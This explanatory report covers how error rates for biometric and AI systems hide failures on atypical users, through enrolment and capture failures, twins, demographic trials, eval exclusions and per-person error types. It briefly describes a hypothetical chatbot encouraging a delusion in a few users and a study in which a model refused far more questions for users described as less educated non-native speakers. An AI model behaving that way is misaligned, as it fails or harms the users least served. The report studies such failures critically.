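# Measuring AI performance on users far from the training distribution

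## Biometric error rates and what makes a user atypical

An AI system learns from examples and usually works best on inputs that resemble them. Its training distribution is the range of faces, voices, languages, illnesses and ways of asking a question in those examples, and how often each appears. An atypical user is a person whose traits or inputs are rare in that distribution. A system can score very well on average and still work badly for these users.

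Suppose one system fails every user once in a thousand attempts, while another always fails the same one user in a thousand and never fails anyone else. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, both have an error rate of 0.1%. The second system has a tail failure, meaning a failure that is rare over all users but frequent or severe for a few of them. Tail failures can appear in capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do a task correctly, such as transcribing a sentence. They can also appear in alignment evaluations, which test whether a system behaves as its developers and users intend, for instance without deceiving or harming them. A chatbot might answer nearly everyone responsibly but encourage a delusion in the few users who express one.

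Biometric systems automatically recognize people by traits such as their faces, fingerprints, irises and voices. Testers of these systems have dealt with tail failures since the 1990s. The error rates are unusually easy to define because each check ends in a yes or a no, and a tester who knows the person's identity can mark that answer right or wrong.

### From photograph to decision

A common biometric task is linking a living person to an identity card. Patrick Grother set out the steps in a talk, *Face Recognition* (2026). He works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition software.

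At enrolment, software scans the portrait on the card or takes a new photograph, then finds and straightens the face. A neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template or an embedding. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, calls whatever the system stores the reference. Later, the person looks into a phone or a camera at a gate. The new sample, called the probe, goes through the same processing to produce a second list. A comparison program then computes a similarity score from the two lists. If the score reaches a threshold T, the system classifies the samples as coming from the same person, and otherwise as coming from different people. A fuller system also checks the quality of the picture, requests another if necessary, and looks for signs of an attack.

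A voice check follows the same steps with a microphone, and changes in pitch cause problems similar to those head angle causes for faces. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) allows the reference to be either one ideal sample or a model of the range over which a user's features vary.

The system's owner sets the threshold T as a matter of policy, and must set it separately for each algorithm because scores have no common scale. Grother showed this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from the company Paravision gave the pair a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match them because about one in 500 comparisons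 of different people would score that high.

### Two errors and one threshold

That last figure is a false match rate (FMR). Mansfield and Wayman defined it as the probability that the system wrongly declares a sample to match a randomly chosen template belonging to someone else. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the probability that the system wrongly declares a sample not to match a template from the same person. Testers estimate both by counting:

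FMR(T) = different-person comparisons scoring T or more ÷ all different-person comparisons

FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons scoring below T ÷ all same-person comparisons

In a made-up example of how the two rates move, five same-person comparisons score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and five different-person comparisons score 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Threshold T | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
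| 0.35 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 40% |

Raising T can only turn matches into non-matches, so FMR never rises and FNMR never falls. A high enough T brings FMR to 0 and FNMR to 1 (NIST, 2019). No threshold in the example removes both errors, because one pair of strangers scores higher (0.60) than one pair of photographs of the same person (0.55). Only a better algorithm or better pictures can separate those scores. Testers therefore either plot FNMR against FMR over all thresholds, called a detection error trade-off curve, or fix one rate and report the other.

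NIST's one-to-one test fixes the false match rate (FMR), often at one in a million. Developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms by March 2026, and Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that the one ranked 112th on border photographs had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.0108. A middling algorithm therefore rejects about one in 93 comparisons of the same person while accepting one in a million comparisons of different people.

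Both rates are measured per comparison, but a person at a gate may get several tries. With an FNMR of 2% and three tries, the chance of failing all three would be 0.02³, or eight in a million, if the failures were independent. When a person's face or finger causes the failures, they are not independent, and the chance of failing all three is higher.

### Rare in the data, rare among users, hard for the system

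People use "atypical" to mean that a person is rare in the training data, rare among a system's users, or hard for the system, in that it makes more mistakes on them. A person who fits one of these meanings often does not fit the others. Here, "atypical" on its own means rare in the training data.

Language is the easiest case. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa but makes up very little of the text on the web, where developers gather much of their training data. A Hausa speaker is rare in the data of a typical language model but may be an ordinary customer of a phone company in Kano that uses one. Only a test can show whether the model is actually bad at Hausa.

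Twins are an example for face recognition, and they are not especially rare. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, twins, triplets and other multiples made up about 3.1% of American births in 2024. Grother gives 3.2% for 2022. Most twins are fraternal, and Grother puts identical twins at about 0.7% of Americans.

Face recognition algorithms are very poor at telling twins apart. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, ran the algorithms in NIST's one-to-one test on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons of unrelated people of the same sex would give a false match. Five of the most accurate algorithms then falsely matched identical twins in at least 99.5% of comparisons, and fraternal twins of the same sex in 78% to 85%. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem,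 because two twins score almost as high as two photographs of one person, so the system would start rejecting genuine users at rates no operator could accept. Algorithms that did better on police mugshots did no better on twins, and the few that seemed to tell twins apart also failed to match a twin to his or her own photograph.

Identical twins each match their own reference, but they also match each other's. Describing a user as "hard for the system" therefore requires specifying the type of error, because a person can have an excellent false non-match rate (FNMR) and no protection against one particular impostor. The usual false match rate (FMR) would never reveal this. Mansfield and Wayman told testers to exclude comparisons between identical twins on the ground that genetically identical traits produce a different distribution of scores. That is defensible if the aim is to measure false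 matches between strangers, but it means that a product with a published FMR of one in a million can have a rate of nearly one in one for identical twins.

*Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether rarity in the training data causes the errors on twins, but that evidence is incomplete. The researchers collected 21,120 image pairs from 80 sets of celebrity twins and tested 12 matchers. Each matcher averaged at least 97% accuracy on five standard test sets, but only 73% to 77% on the twins, where guessing would give 50%. This test is easier than NIST's because the researchers chose the threshold using other twins. More than half of the sets had a mole or other mark that distinguishes the siblings. For three sets, the researchers edited the mark out of one sibling's photographs and ran a matcher again. The scores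 barely changed, so the matcher was not using a feature that helps people tell the twins apart.

Zang and colleagues suggest two reasons why face matchers have trouble separating identical twins. Twins probably account for far less than 1% of the people in the training sets, so a network gains little by learning to separate them. Developers also commonly mirror training images left to right, which teaches a network to ignore which side of the face a mark is on. Zang and colleagues retrained one matcher without mirroring, and it scored 78.6% instead of 76.5%, a difference within the noise. They could not test the rarity explanation. Work on sunglasses and beards suggests that a condition has to affect about a fifth of the people in a training set before accuracy noticeably improves, which for the largest public sets would mean finding 60,000 to 200,000 pairs of twins.

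Nguyen (2026), in *AHAN*, built a network to tell twins apart and trained it using each person's twin as the hardest non-matching example. It scored 92.3% on a different collection of twins, compared with 88.9% for the best earlier methods. Current systems score over 99.8% on standard tests. Training on twins may therefore help, but the network also had a new design, and most of the gap between twins and standard tests remained.

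How hard someone is to recognize depends on the system as well as the person. NIST's iris tests include identical twins. Its May 2026 report card cites work by John Daugman, who found only a small correlation between twins' irises with the traditional matching algorithm, but a much stronger one with at least some newer deep-learning methods. The same twins may be impossible to tell apart with a face recognition system, no harder to tell apart than unrelated people with an older iris system, and somewhat harder with a newer one.

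### The capture envelope

Grother gave the 2026 talk the subtitle "A solved problem?", and the answer was yes, on conditions. They concern searches, in which software looks for one face in a large database, rather than the one-to-one check described above. A search will succeed 100% of the time, Grother holds, if:

- the operator uses a recent, leading algorithm;
- the database does contain another photograph of the person;
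- that photograph is no more than X years old (Grother leaves X open);
- nobody has manipulated the image;
- the image has only limited quality problems.

Even then Grother adds caveats for twins, covered faces, attacks, demographics and the details of the application.

Grother calls the condition on quality the capture envelope, meaning the range of pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur and other factors within which one can expect face recognition to work. For pose, the head should tilt towards a shoulder by no more than 8 degrees and turn sideways or nod by no more than 5 degrees.

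Good algorithms now often succeed well outside those limits. Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people and searched for it with other pictures. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked the portrait first when given photographs with his head turned 50 or 60 degrees. In the 2026 version of the exercise, algorithms did so from a full profile. But they are not reliable on such images, and some failures are more harmful than a rejection. Grother showed that very small faces, 32 by 24 pixels, can give high scores against the wrong person, and that FMR rises along with FNMR as a head turns away from the camera. He advises keeping such images away from the network altogether. This protects the system's accuracy but leaves anyone who cannot supply a better image without a result. Testers count those people separately, as failures to enrol or to acquire a sample.

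Among the errors that remain, Grother lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury. An operator can retake a poor image, but another attempt will not enable a child, a person with an injured face, or somebody who cannot hold their head within 5 degrees of straight to meet the required conditions. Errors from ageing can be large. When a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched 1.6 million people, it missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years before. Former teenagers are common among the users of any system. A 100% success rate among people who meet the conditions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people meet them.

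### How the testing rules developed

Before 2000 there were no common rules for such counting. Mansfield and Wayman reviewed two decades of biometric tests and found conflicting protocols even within single organisations. Issue 1 of the *Best Practices* appeared in February 2000 and drew heavily on two NIST documents, one of them about speaker verification. A British test programme covering seven products then revealed shortcomings in Issue 1, and the revised version of August 2002 included more on how the size of a test limits what it can establish.

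ISO and IEC, which jointly publish standards for information technology, issued *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC 19795-1) in April 2006. They replaced it in May 2021 with the current edition, which mainly updates the vocabulary and adds detail on transaction times, computing load and graphs.

A standard for measuring differences between demographic groups took longer. In 2002, Mansfield and Wayman wrote that demographic factors were so poorly understood that this would always limit what tests could predict. ISO/IEC published a separate part on the subject, 19795-10, in October 2024. *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024) sets requirements for estimating and reporting how error rates, enrolment failures and processing times vary between demographic groups. Both 19795-1 and 19795-10 are already due for revision. ISO/IEC put a draft third edition of 19795-1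 to a vote in mid-2026, and DIN, the German standards body, took public comments on it until 15 September.

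## People left out of the error rate

The false non-match rate (FNMR) covers only comparisons that the software completed, so it excludes people who never get as far as a comparison. A fingerprint system that does not register bricklayers with worn fingertips will have a lower FNMR than one that registers them and sometimes fails to match them, even though the first system serves the bricklayers worse.

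Mansfield and Wayman pointed out that an accurate matching algorithm does little for people who cannot enrol, or who enrol but later cannot give a satisfactory image. Testers use two additional rates to count these people.

### Failure to enrol and failure to acquire

The failure-to-enrol rate (FTE) is the share of people for whom the system cannot create a usable reference. ISO/IEC (2021) requires testers to include people who cannot present the trait, people whose samples are too poor, and people who have a reference but cannot reliably match it when staff check that it works. If staff skipped that check, people in the last group would enrol, and their later failures would count as false non-matches.

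The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is the share of attempts after enrollment in which the system captures no usable sample. The camera may not take a picture, the software may not find the face or extract its features, or the picture may fall below the system's quality limit. The rate also includes attempts that fail because an enrolled person has a bandaged finger.

Testers normally compute the failure-to-enrol rate (FTE) over people and the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) over attempts, so someone who tries ten times a day can affect FTA far more than someone who comes once a month. Mansfield and Wayman preferred to average error rates over users, because an average over attempts gives more weight to heavy users and people who need several tries.

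Tests on stored data miss part of both rates. As ISO/IEC notes, some photographs in an existing collection may be too poor for the software to process, but the collection contains nobody who failed to produce a photograph.

### Adding up the failures

Suppose 10,000 people try to enrol in a system, and everyone who succeeds comes back once to use it. Enrolment fails for 500 people, a failure-to-enrol rate (FTE) of 5%. Of the remaining 9,500, 380 cannot give a usable sample, a failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) of 4%. The software compares the other 9,120 with their enrolled references and wrongly rejects 228, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2.5%. The overall error rate is therefore 2.5% of the people compared, 6.4% of those enrolled, or 11.1% of everyone who tried to enrol, depending on who is counted.

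| Rate | Failures | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 228 | 9,120 completed comparisons | 2.5% |
| False reject rate (FRR) | 228 + 380 = 608 | 9,500 attempts by enrolled people | 6.4% |
| Generalised false reject rate | 608 + 500 = 1,108 | 10,000 people who tried to enrol | 11.1% |

The formulas follow the same steps. An enrolled person fails either because the system gets no usable sample, which happens in a share FTA of attempts, or because the system gets one and wrongly rejects it. The second can only happen in the remaining share, 1 − FTA:

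FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

The generalised rate adds the people who never enrolled, in the same way:

Generalised FRR = FTE + (1 − FTE) × FRR

Successes are often easier to work with. A person must pass every stage to get through, so the generalised success rate is (1 − FTE) × (1 − FTA) × (1 − FNMR), here 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.975, or 88.9%. Testers measure each rate only among people who passed the previous stage, so this calculation does not assume that the failures are independent.

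Mansfield and Wayman's formula for FRR has an extra term for systems that sort references into bins and search only one. Without bins, that term is zero and the formula reduces to the one above. Both formulas assume one attempt per visit. If a system allows three, ISO/IEC tells testers to measure the rejection rate directly from real sequences of attempts, because someone who has failed once is more likely than average to fail again.

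By convention, the generalised rate counts a person who could not enrol as if they had enrolled and then been rejected every time. ISO/IEC calls this convention typical and allows others, provided the tester reports which one they used.

Leaving people out also makes a system look more secure. In a test that compares every participant with every other, a person who could not enrol can neither pass as somebody else nor have a reference for somebody else to match. ISO/IEC therefore gives this formula for the generalised false accept rate:

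Generalised FAR = FMR × (1 − FTA) × (1 − FTE)²

With the numbers above, the result is 13% lower than the false match rate (FMR) because the system processed fewer people, not because the matching algorithm is better at telling strangers apart.

### Why stricter quality control lowers match errors

Most systems check a sample's quality before comparing it, and reject samples that fall below a limit someone has chosen. Poor samples cause a large share of matching errors, so a stricter limit removes many of those errors from the count, but it also removes samples that would have matched.

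In a made-up example, enrolled people make 1,000 attempts. Of these, 900 produce clear pictures, and the software wrongly rejects 9 of them. The other 100 produce poor pictures, and the software wrongly rejects 40.

| | FTA | FNMR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality limit | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| All poor pictures refused | 10% | 1.0% | 10.9% |

The limit cuts the false non-match rate (FNMR) by about four fifths, but it more than doubles the number of people turned away, from 49 to 109. Sixty of the refused pictures would have matched.

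The real effect may be smaller than this, because people can try again and, as Mansfield and Wayman observed, stricter thresholds make users present themselves more carefully. But a second try helps a person who happened to move more than it helps a person with a tremor. Stricter limits at enrolment have the same effect, except that the failures are counted in the failure-to-enrol rate (FTE).

Mansfield and Wayman thought the vendor was probably best placed to choose the trade-off, and ISO/IEC also tells testers to follow the vendor's advice on quality limits. This makes sense if the aim is to see the product at its best, but it lets the vendor influence whether a failure counts as a matching error or a failure to acquire. FNMR alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two products. ISO/IEC requires testers to calculate FTA, FMR and FNMR at the same quality setting, which at least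 stops them from taking each rate from the setting where it looks best.

A buyer can set separate limits for enrolment and matching, as the Home Office did for trials in which people recorded their own fingerprints with a phone. Biometric Update's *UK plans next round of biometrics self-enrollment trials for apps and kiosks* gave the targets as more than 95% of people completing enrolment and a false rejection rate of 0.2%. If the second figure covers only people who enrolled, a product that just met both targets would fail 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002, or about 5.2% of people, which is 26 times the false rejection target. Nearly all of those failures would occur at enrolment.

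### The UK Passport Service trial

An earlier British trial, with results published in May 2005, shows what can happen when enrolment failures fall mainly on one group. Atos Origin ran it for the UK Passport Service, the Home Office and the driver licensing agency as part of research for a national identity card. According to Finextra's *ID card trial exposes biometric failings*, more than 10,000 people took part. The detailed results came from 2,000 people chosen to match the general population and another 750 who were disabled. Staff tried to enrol each person's face, fingerprints and irises, then took new scans and compared them with the stored ones.

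BBC News' *ID trials reveal scan problems* (2005) reported that iris verification worked for 96% of the representative group and 91% of the disabled group. For fingerprints the figures were 81% and 80%, and for faces 69% and 48%. IFSEC Insider's *The Big Issue* (2005) concluded that iris scanning was the most reliable of the three. Almost a year later, The Register's *More accurate on the eye* (2006) still gave the trial's result as 96%, 81% and 69%, which were the figures for the representative group.

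Those percentages leave out the people who could not enrol. In *UK Identity Cards and Social Exclusion* (2005), the campaign group Privacy International published the enrolment failures from the official report. The last column below shows the share who enrolled multiplied by the share of those who then passed.

| Trait and group | Could not enrol | Passed, of those enrolled | Passed, of everyone who tried |
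|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, disabled participants | 39% | 91% | 56% |
| Iris, other participants | 9–12% | 96% | 84–87% |
| Fingerprint, disabled participants | 3.9% | 80% | 77% |
| Fingerprint, other participants | 0.7% | 81% | 80% |
| Face, disabled participants | 2% | 48% | 47% |

Counting enrolment failures widens the gap between the groups for iris scans from 5 points to about 30. Of every 100 disabled participants, 39 failed at enrolment and between five and six failed at verification, so the published 91% success rate reflects only about one in eight of the failures. Counting enrolment failures also changes the ranking. Iris scanning was the best of the three methods for most people, but disabled participants had a much better chance with a fingerprint.

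The 56% figure is correct only if none of the 39% eventually enrolled. If some did, it is too low. Privacy International wrote that these people were unable to register an iris, while Finextra wrote that they experienced problems with enrolment. Privacy International's reading is probably right, since it reported the 39% as a failure rate alongside the 9–12% for other participants, but the organisation was campaigning against the card and had no reason to choose the milder wording. Finextra also gave the iris success rate for the representative group as around 90%, against 96% elsewhere. The 90% is close to the share of that group who enrolled, so Finextra may have mixed up the two stages.

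Earlier estimates of how many people an iris system would leave out were much lower. *The Identity Project* (Davies, Hosein and Whitley, 2005), a critical assessment by the London School of Economics of the card scheme, collected several. BT, the telecoms company, had told Parliament that about one person in 10,000 lacks a suitable iris. A test at the National Physical Laboratory had found an FTE of 0.5%, which was one person out of only 200.

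These figures measure different things. BT counted people whose eyes have no usable iris, while the trial's figure covers people who could not complete an enrolment session, many of whom may have had usable irises that the camera could not capture. BBC News reported that 31% of the disabled volunteers found it very or fairly difficult to position themselves for the scan. Results also depend on who took part. Davies and colleagues observed that trials of iris recognition often excluded people who could not use it, and that most biometric trials had used volunteers who were mainly white male professionals aged 20 to 55.

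The Home Office minister, Tony McNulty, replied that the trial was meant to study people's experience and did not test the technology. The trial used only one set of equipment in one kind of booth, and a better camera might have enrolled many more people. But Potter (2005) reported in *Biometric trial results* that the trial was designed to include exception cases, such as people likely to have difficulty enrolling. It is therefore better evidence on enrolment than most trials of its time.

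McNulty also said that the high failure rates partly explained why the card would carry all three biometrics. That is a reasonable answer to failures at enrolment, since everyone in the representative group could enrol at least one trait and only 0.62% of the disabled group could enrol none. Privacy International multiplied that 0.62% by Britain's 10 million disabled people and estimated that 62,000 would be unable to register at all. But 0.62% of a group of 750 is about five people, so the true number could be several times smaller or larger. Enrolling a trait also does not guarantee that it will work later. A disabled person who could enrol only a face would have had about an even chance of passing the next check.

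### Rules for recording and excluding data

A tester can produce almost any FTE by changing how many tries each person gets. Privacity International wrote that 2% of Black participants in the trial could not give fingerprints and that 45% needed several attempts. *UK* (2005), by the civil liberties group Statewatch, links to the same official report and gives a fingerprint success rate of 54.70% for Black participants. The two accounts agree if Statewatch's figure is for first attempts, since 54.7% and 45% add up to almost 100%. If so, allowing only one attempt would have given an FTE of about 45%, compared with 2% under the rule the trial used.

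Mansfield and Wayman told testers to fix the enrolment policy before the test. The policy should set the maximum number of attempts or the maximum time allowed, and how staff will help someone who fails. The help needs to be fixed because staff get better at giving it. A supervisor who has learned by the third week how to get a print from a dry finger will enrol people they would have given up on in the first week, so the test combines results from two different policies.

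Staff should log every attempt during the test, including those that yield no sample. Mansfield and Wayman warned in particular about software that stores a sample only if it matches the person's reference. Suppose enrolled users make 1,000 attempts on such a system and it wrongly rejects 50. The log will contain 950 attempts, all of them matches, and a tester who relies on it will calculate an FNMR of zero. If the software cannot be changed, somebody has to stand beside the machine and write down the failures.

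They also allowed testers to exclude data only for causes fixed in advance and independent of the comparison score. If a volunteer presents the wrong finger, the tester can remove the sample and record the removal. A tester may not remove an enrolment from a laboratory test just because it is an outlier. Nor may a tester discard an attempt because they suspect the user was playing about, unless there is outside evidence of misuse.

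The rule about scores exists because low scores between samples of the same person are the errors being measured. A tester who checks the low scores for bad pictures will find some, because clear pictures seldom score low. Equally bad pictures that happened to match stay in the data because nobody had a reason to check them. Each deletion may be defensible, but the FNMR still comes out too low.

ISO/IEC later made the rule stricter. Testers may discard samples, by hand or automatically, only under formal criteria that they document and report. They must also report how many samples they removed. The standard gives the example of discarding a fingerprint that covers less than 0.25 square centimetres. It also forbids testers from retrying a genuine user at increasingly lenient settings until they get a match.

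### What drops out of AI evaluations

Speech recognisers and language models usually have no enrolment stage, but people and answers go missing from their denominators as well.

Refusals are the closest counterpart to a failure to acquire. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) asked models 4,326 short factual questions and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. They published accuracy over attempted questions and over all questions, so the effect of excluding unattempted questions is easy to see for two models of that year.

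| Model | Not attempted | Correct, of those attempted | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 44.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.6% | 38.2% |

The two columns on the right are related like the verification and overall rates in the passport trial. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% of the questions and answered 44.5% of those correctly, which is 28.9% of all questions. It is ahead of GPT-4o if unattempted questions are left out of the denominator, and behind if they count as failures. Both columns are valid, because a person who needs an answer gets one more often from GPT-4o, while a person who would be harmed by a false answer may prefer a model that declines. In the passport trial, a failed capture is no better for the person than a rejected fingerprint, so the case for always counting a missing answer as a failure is weaker here than it was there.

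Leaving refusals out of the error rate hides failures on unusual users if those few users get most of the refusals. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of the user before each test question. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated person who was not a native speaker of English, and 3.6% when there was no biography. If a tester scored only the answered questions, the results for that user would be missing about three times as many questions as the results without a biography. These figures come from invented users and one old model, so the difference may not be the same size for real people today.

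Some answers go missing because the scoring program cannot read them. In a multiple-choice test, the program may need a single letter, but the model may answer with a paragraph or a letter from another alphabet. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, the program can read 800 of the answers, and 640 of those are right. The accuracy is 80% of readable answers but 64% of all questions. An unreadable answer may still be correct, and if all 200 were, the accuracy would be 84%. A tester who cannot check them by hand can report the range from 64% to 84%, which is wide enough to show that the program needs fixing.

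A developer can also leave out a whole language. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 98 languages, but its developer guide listed as supported only those with a word error rate below 50%, roughly one error for every two words spoken. The list is useful for telling customers that the other languages work badly, but presenting an average over the supported languages as Whisper's error rate is misleading. That average omits both the words spoken in the other languages and the errors made on them, and those languages were excluded for having too many errors. Mansfield and Wayman ruled out this kind of exclusion because it depends on the score.

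The annotators who supply the right answers can also be left out. Developers pay annotators to judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe, and commonly remove those who fail attention checks or work carelessly. For one part of a safety dataset, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people rate 350 conversations and removed 19 raters for low-quality work. The share of raters who find a reply unsafe is then calculated from 104 people instead of 123. If 52 of the 104 call a reply unsafe, the published share is 50%. With the other 19 included, it could be between 42% and 58%.

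Removing an annotator who clicks the same button 350 times is fair because the reason has nothing to do with their opinions. But if a check uses a conversation with a supposedly obvious answer, annotators who honestly see it differently fail, and the dataset loses the kind of disagreement that a diverse group of raters was meant to supply. A check that relies on fast reading may also remove people working in a second language.

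Test builders also delete questions on which annotators disagree. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with five labels for each pair. For 176 of the 10,000 test pairs, no label got three votes, and researchers usually leave these out. Accuracy is then the share of the remaining 9,824 pairs on which a model agrees with the majority label. It is better to report how many pairs were left out and, if possible, whose labels were in the minority, than to count the 176 as failures. Counting them would lower a score of 90% to 88.4%, but it would unfairly penalize the model on pairs that have no agreed answer.

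Finally, the error rate leaves out users who have given up. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people try a voice assistant. It fails to understand 100 of them at the first request, and they never come back. The other 900 make ten requests each, and it handles 95% of these correctly. The success rate over all requests is 8,550 out of 9,100, or 94%. Averaged over people, as Mansfield and Wayman advised, it is 85.5%. In the second month, the logs no longer include the 100 people who left, so both rates rise to 95% even though the assistant has not improved. A satisfaction survey of current users would also leave these people out.

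### Exclusions that are justified

A developer may have good reasons to exclude some people. OpenAI's terms of use set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, and few parents would want the company to count every seven-year-old it turns away as a failure. Grother's advice to keep very low-quality images away from a face recognition network is also sound, because such images can match the wrong person.

ISO/IEC's concept of a target population, the people who would use the application under evaluation, helps decide who should count in the error rate. If seven-year-olds are outside it, they do not belong in the denominator, and the tester should say so. But disabled people were plainly part of the target population for a national identity card, and no statement about the limits of iris cameras could have changed that. A speech recogniser that does not support Hausa may be a good product in Finland,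 but leaving out Hausa is a failure if a phone company in Kano uses the recogniser to answer its customers.

A minimum age in the terms of use does not necessarily keep children off the service. If some lie about their age, the system's failures with them still count, but a test that includes only adults will miss those failures. An operator who relies on an age limit therefore needs a separate estimate of how many children get past it, which a tester cannot get by testing the model.

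A more practical objection is that the generalised rate combines failures with very different consequences. A traveller who cannot enrol an iris at an airport joins the queue for a passport officer and loses a few minutes. An enrolled patient whom the system rejects at a hospital desk may have no alternative ready. A single rate of 11.1% does not show which of these problems a system mostly causes. The separate rates should therefore appear beside the combined one, both for each group and overall. The combined rate is still needed, because without it a reader of the passport trial's results has to find the 39% and do the multiplication.

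The UK now requires certified digital identity services to report on who they may be excluding. The government's *Inclusion monitoring report findings 2025* describes a survey of around 40 questions covering topics such as accessibility, identity evidence and biometrics. The results are anonymous and do not assess individual services, so a public agency cannot use them to work out which of two services would turn away fewer of its users.

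## Failures concentrated in a few individuals

Even after counting every person and every failure, a tester still has to find out whether the failures are spread across all users or concentrated in a few. Users who fail occasionally can succeed by trying again, but a user who always fails needs another way to get access. One comparison per person gives the same error rate in both cases, so the tester needs several samples from each person.

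### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Researchers who built systems to recognise people by voice had long called speakers sheep if the systems worked well for them and goats if they did not. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, turned this folklore into statistical tests. They had a practical reason. In an analysis of NIST's 1997 speaker recognition evaluation, the false alarm rate varied by a factor of nine depending on which speakers happened to be in the sample, with the miss rate held fixed. (A miss is a false non-match and a false alarm is a false match.)

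They defined four types of speaker:

- Sheep are the ordinary majority, for whom systems work reasonably well.
- Goats are especially hard to recognise and cause a disproportionate share of the misses.
- Lambs are especially easy to imitate, so a randomly chosen speaker is unusually likely to pass as one of them.
- Wolves are especially good at imitating, so their speech is unusually likely to pass as somebody else's.

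Sheep are the default and need no test. For the other three, Doddington and colleagues used the scores to test the null hypothesis that speakers do not differ. Let f(j, k) be the distribution of scores that speaker j's speech gets against speaker k's stored voice model.

| Type | Scores examined | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Goats | f(k, k), speakers against their own models | The distribution is the same for every speaker k |
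| Lambs | f(j, k) with j and k different | The distribution does not depend on k, whose model it is |
| Wolves | f(j, k) with j and k different | The distribution does not depend on j, who is speaking |

The data came from NIST's 1998 evaluation, in which 12 systems processed telephone speech from 500 people, half of them women. Phones and recording conditions also affect scores, so the researchers limited their influence as much as they could. They kept only women, 30-second test segments, test calls from a different number than the training calls, and phones with one type of microphone. This left 535 same-speaker trials from 154 women.

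The official evaluation had compared each segment with only ten models, too few for the lamb and wolf tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore reran its system on every combination of segment and model, which produced 399,462 different-speaker trials. The detailed results come from this one system, but the researchers expected them to hold generally because most other sites used similar systems.

For the goat test, they averaged each woman's scores against her own model and calculated the range that would contain 95% of these averages if all the women were equally recognisable. They regarded women below the range as goats. They then applied the Kruskal–Wallis test to the 39 women with at least five test segments. This test ranks all the scores together, adds up the ranks for each speaker and checks whether the sums differ by more than chance allows. The sums did, at the 0.01 significance level.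 Similar tests on about 220 women also rejected the null hypotheses for lambs and wolves.

Being a lamb and being a wolf were mildly correlated, at about 0.26, but neither had any apparent relation to being a goat. The people a system often rejects (goats) are therefore not generally the people impostors can easily imitate (lambs), so a tester has to look for each group separately.

The best-known result is about errors, and it is much weaker evidence that speakers differ than the rank test, which uses every score. At a threshold where the system missed 1% of genuine speakers and accepted 10% of impostors, the most goat-like 25% of the 39 women accounted for 75% of the misses. The other 115 women had at least one trial each, so the 39 had at most 420 of the 535 trials, and a 1% miss rate on 420 trials is about four misses. Four misses can involve at most four women, so errors this rare will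 always look concentrated, even if everybody is equally easy to recognise. The researchers also ranked the women by the same scores that produced the misses.

Doddington and colleagues added two cautions. Rejecting the idea that all speakers are alike does not prove that there are distinct classes of speaker, and they thought it more likely that people vary continuously in how goatish, lambish or wolfish they are. Some of the differences might also come from something associated with the speaker, such as the type of phone she uses. *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues, 2000), a later account of the same evaluation, lists handset type, pitch and noise among the factors that affected performance. Using only one type of microphone reduces the problem, but a woman who made all her test calls on a bad line would still look like a goat.

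### Types that combine both errors

Yager and Dunstone (2010) added four types based on how a person scores both against themselves and against others. Alexander, Forth and colleagues describe how to find them in *Zooplots for Speaker Recognition with Tall and Fat Animals*. The tester plots each person's average genuine score against their average impostor score, then assigns a type to anyone in the top or bottom quarter on both.

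| Type | Score against own samples | Score against other people | What happens to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | High | Low | The system accepts them and rejects impostors |
| Chameleon | High | High | The system accepts them, and impostors more easily too |
| Phantom | Low | Low | The system often rejects them, but also rejects impostors |
| Worm | Low | High | The system often rejects them and accepts impostors |

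The distinction between phantoms and worms matters when an operator wants to help people who are often rejected. Lowering the threshold for a phantom reduces security only slightly, because other people's samples score low against theirs, but lowering it for a worm lets in more impostors.

Some users will always be in the lowest quarter of scores, however good the system is. If genuine and impostor scores were unrelated, chance alone would put a sixteenth of users in each corner of the plot, and a quarter of all users would have an animal name. Yager and Dunstone therefore supplied a statistical test with their definitions. Alexander and colleagues suggest also checking how much each person's scores vary, because high variability usually indicates an underlying problem, whatever the person's type.

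### Does a goat stay a goat?

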